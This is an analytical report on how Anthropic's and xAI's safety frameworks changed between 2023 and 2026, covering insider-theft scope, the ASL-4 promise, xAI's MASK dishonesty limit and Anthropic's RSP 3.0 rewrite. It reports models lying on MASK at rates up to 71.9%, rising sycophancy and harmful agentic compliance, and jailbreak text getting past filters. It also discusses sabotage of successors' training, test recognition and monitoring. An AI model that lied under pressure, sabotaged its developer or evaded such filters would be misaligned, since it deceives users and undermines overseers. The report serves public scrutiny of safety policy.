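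| Insider theft that ASL-3 security must deal with | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| When Anthropic would improve on this | As part of its "ASL-4 preparations" | In preparing for "higher security levels" |

Under the old wording, an insider was outside the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The new wording uses "or" and drops "highly", so any insider who is either sophisticated or working for a state is now outside the standard.

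The footnote also uses "sophisticated" in an unusual way, to describe an insider's access rather than their skill. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request access for a limited time. A basic insider has neither kind of access. The definitions overlap, since someone who could request access but hasn't done so seems to fit both. The main text still lists "internal employees" among the groups that the standard protects against, so a reader who skips the footnote could easily misunderstand its scope.

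Part of the change made little difference because, since version 2.0, the standard had already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising an insider. The new exclusion matters mainly for employees with access who aren't working for a government, such as someone who takes a bribe from a criminal gang or steals the weights out of personal conviction.

Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the danger at CBRN-3 is large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets around the safeguards, than through theft. It therefore argued that the "relatively small number" of employees who might be able to steal a model don't add much risk. At AI R&D-4, the danger it had in mind was a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require theft. Anthropic called the update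 "a minor revision" on its version history page.

### Ryan Greenblatt's objections

The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed that the change was minor. He argued that outsiders couldn't tell how big it was because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many employees had the relevant access or explained what counts as a system that processes model weights. He thought a large share of the technical staff could have such access if it includes any way of working with the weights other than through a locked-down interface.

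Anthropic's security plans from October 2024 give his worry some support. The company intended to replace permanent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, which staff would have to request with a justification and a colleague's approval. This is good security practice, but if Anthropic carried out the plan, everyone allowed to make such a request would fall outside the standard, and that could be many more people than have access on any given day.

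Greenblatt also doubted that a company can protect against criminals without protecting against insiders. Hackers commonly break into an employee's account and use that person's access, so if an employee could steal the weights, an organised cybercrime group, which the standard still covers, may be able to as well. He added that employees who care about security can judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the standard no longer covers such theft, they have less basis for complaining that Anthropic falls short.

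He rejected Anthropic's reasoning about both thresholds. He argued that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread, which would make it available to the amateurs that CBRN-3 is about. At AI R&D-4, a stolen model could greatly speed up a less careful developer's work. ASL-3 security also has to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including some far more capable than Opus 4.

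Greenblatt's argument about AI research is the stronger of the two, but it was about future models. In February 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed AI R&D-4, though it said confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Greenblatt thought somewhat weaker security for Opus 4 was not a big problem, and said other companies' security commitments were worse.

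The timing worried him more. Under the policy, a model that Anthropic can't show to be safely below the threshold must immediately have ASL-3 security or an equivalent stopgap. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, he saw no obvious reason to lower the standard a week before the launch. He therefore suspected that Anthropic might have been breaking its policy until it changed the footnote. He also listed innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic could have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up, or it could have found a problem in a late security review and then contained it.

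The documents don't contain enough evidence to settle this. In its launch statement for the new safeguards, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, which makes theft harder for an insider acting alone. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that rate, and the unusual traffic could expose the theft. Anthropic also wrote that it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", but its policy no longer required it to solve that problem before releasing an ASL-3 model.

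### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported on a different change, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on", rather than define all its future safety levels at once. Lovely wrote that Anthropic was now treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model although its policy didn't publicly define ASL-4.

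An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic contacted him again to say that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this response to the article but argued that the original promise had been more specific. Anthropic had also committed to publishing "warning sign evaluations", and to having both the thresholds and the evaluations ready before it trained an ASL-3 model.

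Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, had meanwhile repeated the claim that ASL-4 was undefined, and accused Anthropic of abandoning the promise because it got in the way of a release. An Anthropic employee replied that this was false. The policy named the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds, and Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both, found it below them and published the details in the system card. Samin retracted the claim and apologised. He said that he had relied on Lovely's report and a quick look at the policy's table of contents, and that he remembered the promise as being about thresholds.

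Samin remembered only part of the 2023 text, in which Anthropic promised to develop "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols". Anthropic fulfilled the part about capabilities in March 2025, when it added the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds. Samin was therefore right to withdraw the claim that nothing was defined, but he could have kept a narrower claim about the evaluations.

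The employee's reply had a mistake of its own, or at least a confusing label. Despite its number, AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, along with a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks from misaligned models. AI R&D-5 is the research threshold that requires ASL-4 security.

Comparing all the versions in order shows that Anthropic weakened the promise in two steps:

- **Version 1.0:** Anthropic would define ASL-4 capabilities and evaluations before training an ASL-3 model.
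- **Version 2.0:** Anthropic would add ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and check a model against them before deploying it. The promise no longer mentioned evaluations, and the deadline had moved from training to deployment.
- **Version 2.1:** Anthropic added the thresholds and dropped the general promise to define each level's evaluations in advance. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

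Anthropic said it took the last step because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This makes sense under the new structure, in which a model can need stricter security without needing stricter deployment rules. Anthropic said it dropped evaluations because its best tests changed too often to be worth writing into a policy that its board had to approve.

Several points remained open after the corrections. The system card shows that Anthropic had tests for the higher thresholds when it released Opus 4, but it had originally promised to define them before training, when they could have given it reason to stop. Anthropic also hadn't specified the ASL-4 safeguards, and wrote only that it planned to add more information in a future update. It is unclear whether the 2023 promise to "define ASL-4" covered those safeguards. In 2023, a safety level included its safeguards,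 but in the more detailed passages Anthropic promised to define only capabilities and evaluations.

Whether Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3 is debatable. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections and was applying them as a precaution because it couldn't clearly rule out the risk. A strict reader could reply that version 1.0 tied the deadline to warning signs so that Anthropic wouldn't have to be certain.

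Some of the disagreement was about whether the policy is a commitment or a provisional plan. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, because the board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold it accountable. That makes careless edits less likely, but everyone involved is part of Anthropic's own governance. Anthropic had written in 2023 that the policy would change as it learned more, but it had also used the word "commit", which is hard to reconcile with a provisional plan.

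### What the redline does to the charge of secrecy

Lovely and Greenblatt both described the changes as quiet. That criticism is weak for the insider footnote, because Anthropic described the edit on its version history page, gave its reasons in the changelog and linked to a redline. The change counts as explained on the disclosure scale used for the other companies. Greenblatt thanked Anthropic for the page and linked to it, though one of his readers couldn't find the redline there and had to ask. His stronger complaint was that Anthropic called the change minor without saying how many people it affected, the one fact that would let anyone check.

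The charge is stronger for the ASL-4 promise. Anthropic's summary of version 2.1 on its version history page mentions the new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but not the old commitment it replaced. After publication, Obsolete added a correction saying that a redline linked on the page did discuss the change. A reader of the article also pointed to the changelog at the end of version 2.1 itself, where Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise.

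Anthropic disclosed the removal in the full document but not in the summary. This is much better than OpenAI's changelog entry on fine-tuning, which didn't disclose that OpenAI had dropped a requirement, but far more people read a summary than the last page of a policy. Lovely suggested that Anthropic should clearly flag any change important enough to go to the Trust. This wouldn't help much, because under the policy every change goes through the same process, even edits to a footnote.

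Redlines have limits too. In May 2026, Anthropic's list of versions included a redline for version 2.2 but none for 2.0 or 2.1, the versions in which it weakened the ASL-4 promise. A redline between 2.0 and 2.1 wouldn't have shown the whole change, because version 2.0 no longer contained the original wording about evaluations. Readers had to compare version 2.1 with version 1.0 to see how much of the promise remained.

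In July 2026, the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an entry for version 2.1. Anthropic also published redlines for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which made fairly small changes, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026.

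## xAI's framework from placeholder draft to numerical threshold

Trackers can also record when a company fails to publish a promised framework, which requires knowing only the promise and its deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft with placeholder limits when the Seoul deadline arrived. It later set a numerical limit on how often its models may lie, released two models that exceeded it, and removed the limit in June 2026.

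### Who had published by the Seoul deadline

For its Seoul Tracker, The Midas Project (2025) used 10 February 2025 as the deadline for the sixteen original signatories. It graded the quality of each policy as written and, where there was evidence, whether the company was following it. The grades are therefore partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether a document exists.

The Midas Project reported that most of the sixteen, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had "failed to live up to every component" of the promise. This presumably means that each had missed at least one component, not all of them. Of the three companies named, Meta had published a full framework and xAI a draft, while Mistral was missing from the list of published frameworks that METR (2025) compiled in March.

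Ten of the sixteen were on that list, the same ten as in December. Nvidia and Magic were on it too, though they had only just signed the commitments, as MLex (2025) reported three days before the deadline.

### The February 2025 draft

xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 10 February, the day of the deadline. The table compares it with the later versions.

| Version | Risk domains | Limit for loss of control | Limits for misuse |
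|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Placeholders: "X%" lying on the MASK test, "e.g. <50%", and four limits on a model's values | Placeholders for six tests of biological and cyber ability |
| August 2025 | The same two | Lies on fewer than 1 in 2 MASK questions | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |
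| December 2025 | The same two | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| June 2026 | CBRN; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No number | No number |

Every limit in the draft was a placeholder letter followed by an example number. The limit on a test of practical virology, for instance, was "X% (e.g. 15%)", listed next to expert virologists' average score of 22.1%. xAI said it would choose the real numbers later.

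The draft also covered only "future models not currently in development". xAI began training Grok 4 in about September 2024, according to a disclosure attached to its December 2025 framework (xAI, 2025), so the draft wouldn't have applied to that model. The first model in the disclosure to start training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025.

xAI promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. xAI (2025) repeated the promise in a copy of the draft dated 20 February, so a generous reader could extend the deadline to 20 May. xAI missed both dates and released Grok 4 while the framework was still a draft. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, a story for Fortune, criticised the release because it came without a system card, and contrasted this with Musk's warnings about the dangers of AI. A missing safety report for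 a famous new model makes an easier headline than an overdue policy. xAI eventually dealt with both gaps together, as xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the finished framework are both dated 20 August.

### What changed in August

In the finished framework, xAI (2025) kept only one of the draft's example figures, the 50% limit on lying. It dropped the six limits on biological and cyber ability and the four on a model's values, which covered whether a model wants power, wants to spread models like itself, and resists changes to its values.

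In their place, xAI set a limit on how often its models could answer dangerous questions. It built a set of biology and chemistry questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. It set no numerical limit for cyberattacks, because outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional. It also set none for nuclear or radiological weapons, arguing that strict controls on the materials made any information from its models hard to use.

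The draft's example limits would have been hard to meet. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 exceeded all six example limits for biology and cyber. It scored 87% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, against an example limit of 65%, and solved 43% of a set of hacking challenges, against a limit of 30%. These scores don't show that Grok 4 would have failed, since xAI might have applied the limits to models with their safeguards on. The new misuse limit clearly covers what a model will answer, regardless of its underlying knowledge.

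xAI also weakened the link between test scores and release. In the draft, it would consider its safeguards "adequate only if" a model's scores were within the limits. In August it wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on the scores. Similarly, it had said it would immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm, but now said it "may" do so if it decided this was warranted. The August framework has no changelog, so readers had to compare it with the draft to find these edits.

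### How MASK measures lying

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. It has 1,000 questions, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes how the test works:

1. The testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and record its answer.
2. They ask about the same matter separately, without the pressure, to find out what the model believes.
3. They compare the two. The model has lied if it has a consistent belief and its first answer explicitly contradicts it.

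For example, testers might tell a model to promote a product with a known fault, have a customer ask about the fault, and then ask the model about it in a neutral setting. If the model denies the fault to the customer but admits it in the neutral setting, it has lied rather than made a mistake.

The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions. The honesty score is 1 minus that rate, which overstates the model's honesty because it also counts questions that the model dodges or on which it has no consistent belief.

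xAI's reason for using MASK was that a tendency to deceive may increase the risk of losing control of a model. Stein-Perlman disagreed in an AI Lab Watch post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, arguing that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". A model that lies because a user pushes it to is a different problem from one that deceives its developers to pursue its own aims, and a model could do well on MASK and still be dangerous in the second way. He thought the framework did very little to reduce risk. He wrote that xAI hadn't replied to his criticism.

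### The models and the limit

xAI's model cards give these results:

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | Above |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Below |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | Above |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Just below |
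| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Below |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified MASK | Below |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | No limit in force |

Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, exceeded the limit six days after the date on the framework. In the coda to his post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman pointed out the breach and said xAI hadn't directly acknowledged it.

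xAI didn't claim that coding models were exempt from the limit. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company doesn't mention the limit at all. It says the result does "not currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Elsewhere in the same card, it acknowledges that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". It suggests that its safety training may have contributed to the high score by teaching the model to answer anything that doesn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

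The August framework has no exception for coding models, but it does have an escape clause, which says that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark shows. xAI could have argued that the clause covered a coding tool, but only by admitting that the model was over the limit. It made no such argument, so "breach" is a fair description.

The September breach got less attention. Grok 4 Fast can skip its reasoning to answer more quickly, and in that mode it lied on 63% of the questions. xAI again didn't mention the limit in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), and judged the model a low risk for loss of control.

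The same card shows another departure from the framework. In August, xAI had said that it uses the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell its models not to deceive users. But Grok 4 Fast's deployed system prompt had no such instruction. When xAI tried adding a short one, the rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without reasoning, which was still over the limit.

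xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the system prompt that its users get. The Thinking version came in at 49%, one percentage point below the limit. If the 1,000 questions are treated as a random sample, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish this model from one that lies half the time. xAI wrote that training the model to be honest had reduced its lying, yet both versions lied more often than Grok 4. These statements are compatible if Grok 4.1 would have been even worse without the training.

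### Whether an exact number helped

The exact threshold made xAI's compliance much easier to check. Google and its critics could argue over whether Deep Think's gain was a "material increase in performance", but xAI's 71.9% was clearly over its limit of 50%. Stein-Perlman needed only two public documents to find the breach. xAI deserves some credit for publishing results that were over its own limit, which companies with vaguer frameworks never have to do.

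Detection had little effect, however. xAI exceeded the limit again less than a month later, and its framework didn't require it to explain why or to withdraw a model.

The threshold was also easy to meet under narrow test conditions. xAI didn't specify which system prompt or mode to test, although its results show that either can change the score by more than ten points. By April 2026 it was using a modified set of MASK questions. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it didn't report a score for the model's multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together, because the test's prompts interfered with the copies' instructions. xAI could therefore offer that mode to the public without a score to compare with the threshold.

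Other measures had no threshold, and some of them got worse. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reported that Grok 4.1 gave in to users' wrong suggestions at a rate of 19% or 23%, depending on the version, up from 7% for Grok 4. The framework lists sycophancy as a risk factor for loss of control, but xAI never set a threshold for it. Between Grok 4.1 Thinking and Grok 4.20, the rate of lying fell from 49% to 27%, while the rate of compliance with harmful agentic tasks rose from 14% to 30%. There is no evidence that xAI neglected these measures to improve its MASK score, and the MASK threshold was too lenient to require much effort anyway.

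The limit on dangerous questions has a similar weakness. xAI uses a filter to catch restricted questions before they reach the model. For Grok 4.1, the filter missed 3% of biology questions when users asked directly, but 20% when they added text designed to fool it. The first figure is below the limit of 1 in 20, and the second is four times the limit. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through, so the 20% figure doesn't prove another breach. But xAI never specified whether the limit applied to users trying to get around the safeguards, who are the most likely to be dangerous.

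Most of these problems come from the number xAI chose and the test conditions it left out, and xAI could have fixed them without giving up numerical limits. For example, it could have required every released mode to pass the original test with that mode's normal system prompt, and lowered the limit as its models improved.

### The end of the numerical limits

In December 2025 xAI renamed the document the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* and revised it to comply with California's new law. It kept both numerical limits and repeated, word for word, its plan to add more. It also replaced its own definition of catastrophe, which started at more than 100 deaths, with the law's, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

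The next version, which appears to be the latest, took effect on 30 June 2026. In it, xAI (2026) removed both limits and no longer named MASK or any other benchmark. The company now says it will release a model only if the risks are "acceptable", and refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins without giving their values. It didn't explain the removal in the document, which has no changelog.

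Some of the other changes made the framework stricter. xAI added harmful manipulation as a risk domain, using terms from the EU's code of practice, although it had already been testing for manipulation. It promised a full risk assessment at least once a year. Its security plans, which had aimed to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor", now also cover insiders and state-sponsored attackers. xAI also removed the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark's risks. The new framework has firmer language about release, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit. A week after the framework took effect, xAI received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index and fell from fourth place to seventh, Axios reported.

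xAI LLC issued the June framework under its old name, but the company now also trades as SpaceXAI. It used the new name when it released Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The model card is dated six days later.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and calls it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI had changed the grading so that a false statement no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, since an actor playing a swindler isn't lying to the audience. But xAI didn't publish a score under the old grading, so readers can't tell how much of the fall from 27% came from the new rules rather than a more honest model.

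xAI still runs the MASK test. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, and five days later the company corrected the card's results for several tests, including MASK. Under the earlier framework, a correction like that could have moved a model across the limit.

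## Anthropic's rewritten scaling policy of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite. Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 and committed to publishing a list of safety goals and regular risk reports. Nine months later, it still paused the general release of new advanced models.

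### Version 2.2 beside version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has four capability thresholds. The table compares them with the previous version.

| Risk domain | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | CBRN-3: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | The same | Kept, with the ASL-3 safeguards |
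| Novel chemical and biological weapons | CBRN-4: help for state weapons programmes | Help for, say, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to cause harm far beyond COVID-19 | Reworded; stronger security moved into recommendations for the industry |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of both CBRN thresholds | Absent | Dropped |
| Cyber operations | Watched, with no threshold | Absent | Dropped |
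| Autonomous replication | A "checkpoint" | Absent | Dropped |
| AI research, lower threshold | AI R&D-4: replaces a junior remote researcher | Absent | Dropped |
| AI research, upper threshold | AI R&D-5: two years of progress in one | The same, renamed "Automated R&D" | Kept; stronger security moved into recommendations for the industry |
| High-stakes sabotage | No threshold of its own | A model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Added |

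For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for all leading developers in another. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. They now include the security needed to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, roughly Level 4 on the RAND scale that Google DeepMind also uses.

The new sabotage domain covers models that an AI company relies on heavily for its own work. Such a model could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. For models at this threshold, Anthropic plans to describe their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't commit sabotage. It expects to be able to make such an argument for its own models, but doesn't guarantee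 it.

The removal of AI R&D-4 in version 3.0 is harder to interpret. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said that ruling out this threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic removed the threshold just before crossing it, although crossing it would probably have meant little extra work for the company, which already had ASL-3 security and had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

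### From a promise to public goals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) blog, Williams and Freund find no such language in the new policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause.

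Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would also press the US government to act. In the introduction to version 3.0, however, Anthropic describes its old commitments as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description leaves out the footnote's exception and makes the old policy sound more rigid than it was.

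Williams and Freund argue that the rewrite reversed Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and must strengthen them only if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. As a result, when nobody knows how careful the rivals are, Anthropic can carry on with the weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy required it to keep the strong ones.

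The Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, is meant to fill part of the gap. Anthropic must maintain the list and report on its progress, but the goals are "not hard commitments". The company says it will try not to make a goal easier just because it is failing to meet that goal.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records, for example, that in February 2026 the company set a goal of building its own method for finding jailbreaks in the filters that block chemical and biological weapons requests. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of its bug bounty, a programme that pays hundreds of outsiders for jailbreaks. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties run between April and September, and declared the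 goal complete on 6 October.

Readers can check whether Anthropic met that deadline, which they couldn't do with the undefined ASL-4 standards in the old policy. But Anthropic chose the test, ran it and judged the result itself. Some goals were also much easier to meet. In April, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching a set of "moonshot" security projects, though a launch is little evidence that a project will work. It replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

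Risk Reports are the other new requirement. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use, whereas a system card describes one model. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk, say whether it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. It must also admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous.

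These reports are long. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It then lists ways the case could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

### What remains binding

The policy is still voluntary, and Anthropic's board can still approve changes to it. Within that limit, Anthropic made several firm promises in version 3.0 that don't depend on other companies:

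- It will keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse.
- It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months.
- It will get explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models are dangerous anyway.
- It will get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one at the Automated R&D threshold, and also leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.
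- It will protect staff who report violations, and pay for an outside check of its compliance with the policy's procedures about once a year.

The promises at the Automated R&D threshold are ambiguous. Anthropic writes that it "will" achieve an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from people or models. According to a footnote, the column containing this promise only summarises commitments made elsewhere. If "elsewhere" means the Roadmap, the firm wording describes a goal that Anthropic says isn't a hard commitment.

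Anthropic also promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same kind of strong argument. It must then match their overall level of protection before going ahead.

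Neither promise applies in a close race where some competitors have weak safeguards or nobody can tell how good they are. This describes the AI industry in 2026 fairly well. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

A third promise is less demanding. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything while doing so.

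### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one company stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

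The problem is real but only partly explains the change. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and the old policy's footnote already covered that situation. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception when it needed to.

Williams and Freund answer that relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk to a world of dangerous models, even when it added a lot. Anthropic can still make that argument under version 3.0, but it must now publish a comparison with its competitors, explain what it did to promote regulation, and get the board and the Trust to approve.

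The second argument is about honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky argued that this pressured the company to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, which could mislead the public about the risk.

This statement by the leader of the rewrite is surprisingly damaging because it gives outsiders a reason to doubt Anthropic's earlier findings that its models were below its thresholds, though it doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong. Such pressure would matter most in close calls, such as when Anthropic had difficulty ruling out AI R&D-4.

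Requiring less of a developer when its model crosses a threshold should reduce the pressure, but it also weakens the threshold, because those requirements protected the public. Another remedy would have been to let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept that decision for itself and required outside review only after it had concluded that a model was highly capable.

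### Critics and a mixed verdict

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that the change showed how far methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind AI's abilities. He approved of the new reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds that can halt development, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that alarms people. The Midas Project also criticized the change.

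Version 3.0 still has thresholds, so Painter's concern is about what happens when a model reaches them. A Risk Report can describe a serious danger in detail, but it doesn't stop anything. Williams and Freund write that a developer that admits to unacceptable risk in a report and defends the release anyway won't get the same reaction as one that pauses.

They describe their first reaction as "rather negative". They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might copy this change without also adopting the new reports. They also criticised Anthropic for letting people believe the old promise was binding. Some people have lost trust in its commitments as a result, and the company will have to earn that trust back by following the new ones.

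Their view improved as they studied the policy. Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and no other leading company gave such a structured explanation for going ahead with internal models. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they thought the lost promise was worth less than it seemed. They concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise the company won't keep.

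That conclusion holds only if Anthropic had no better option, and Williams and Freund suggest several. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a set level of ability. Neither would have forced it to stop while its rivals continued. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely", but Anthropic's efforts still seemed to them to fall short of what its own reasoning called for.

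### What outside readers found

Anthropic announced the central change, explained it in the policy's introduction and discussed it with TIME, so no one had to compare versions of the policy to find it. The change counts as "explained" on the disclosure scale.

Many of the smaller changes were less clear. Anthropic promised to record differences in its changelog, but the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long. It calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to Anthropic's announcement for a summary. The missing redline matters less, because a redline of a complete rewrite would mark almost all the text as changed. A table showing what happened to each old commitment would have been more useful.

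Williams and Freund found that the new policy dropped nuclear and radiological risks, and all references to cyber operations, without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, given OpenAI's argument about classified knowledge and scarce materials, but less so for cyberattacks, which OpenAI kept on its list and later rated as Critical for one of its models.

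Their comparison doesn't mention that version 3.0 also removes the autonomous replication checkpoint. In less than two and a half years, autonomous replication went from a threshold that could halt training to a checkpoint, and then was dropped. Version 3.0 also removes the footnote explaining why Anthropic didn't cover persuasion.

A simple word search for the old promise can be misleading. Version 3.0 contains the phrase "commitment not to train or deploy", but only in the changelog entry for October 2024, where Anthropic said it was "maintaining" that commitment.

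In April, Anthropic said that outside readers had pointed out two unclear passages in the policy, and it rewrote both in version 3.1. One defined the Automated R&D threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of researchers. The other concerned whether Anthropic could pause when the policy didn't require it to.

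### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the Automated R&D threshold; says Anthropic may pause in other circumstances | Mostly clearer |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; requires regular briefings for the Trust | Stricter |
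| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel weapons; changes the rules for updates on single models; renames the sabotage domain | Mixed |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the Automated R&D threshold; lets fewer staff see full Risk Reports; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mixed |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates what doubling the rate of progress means. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less.

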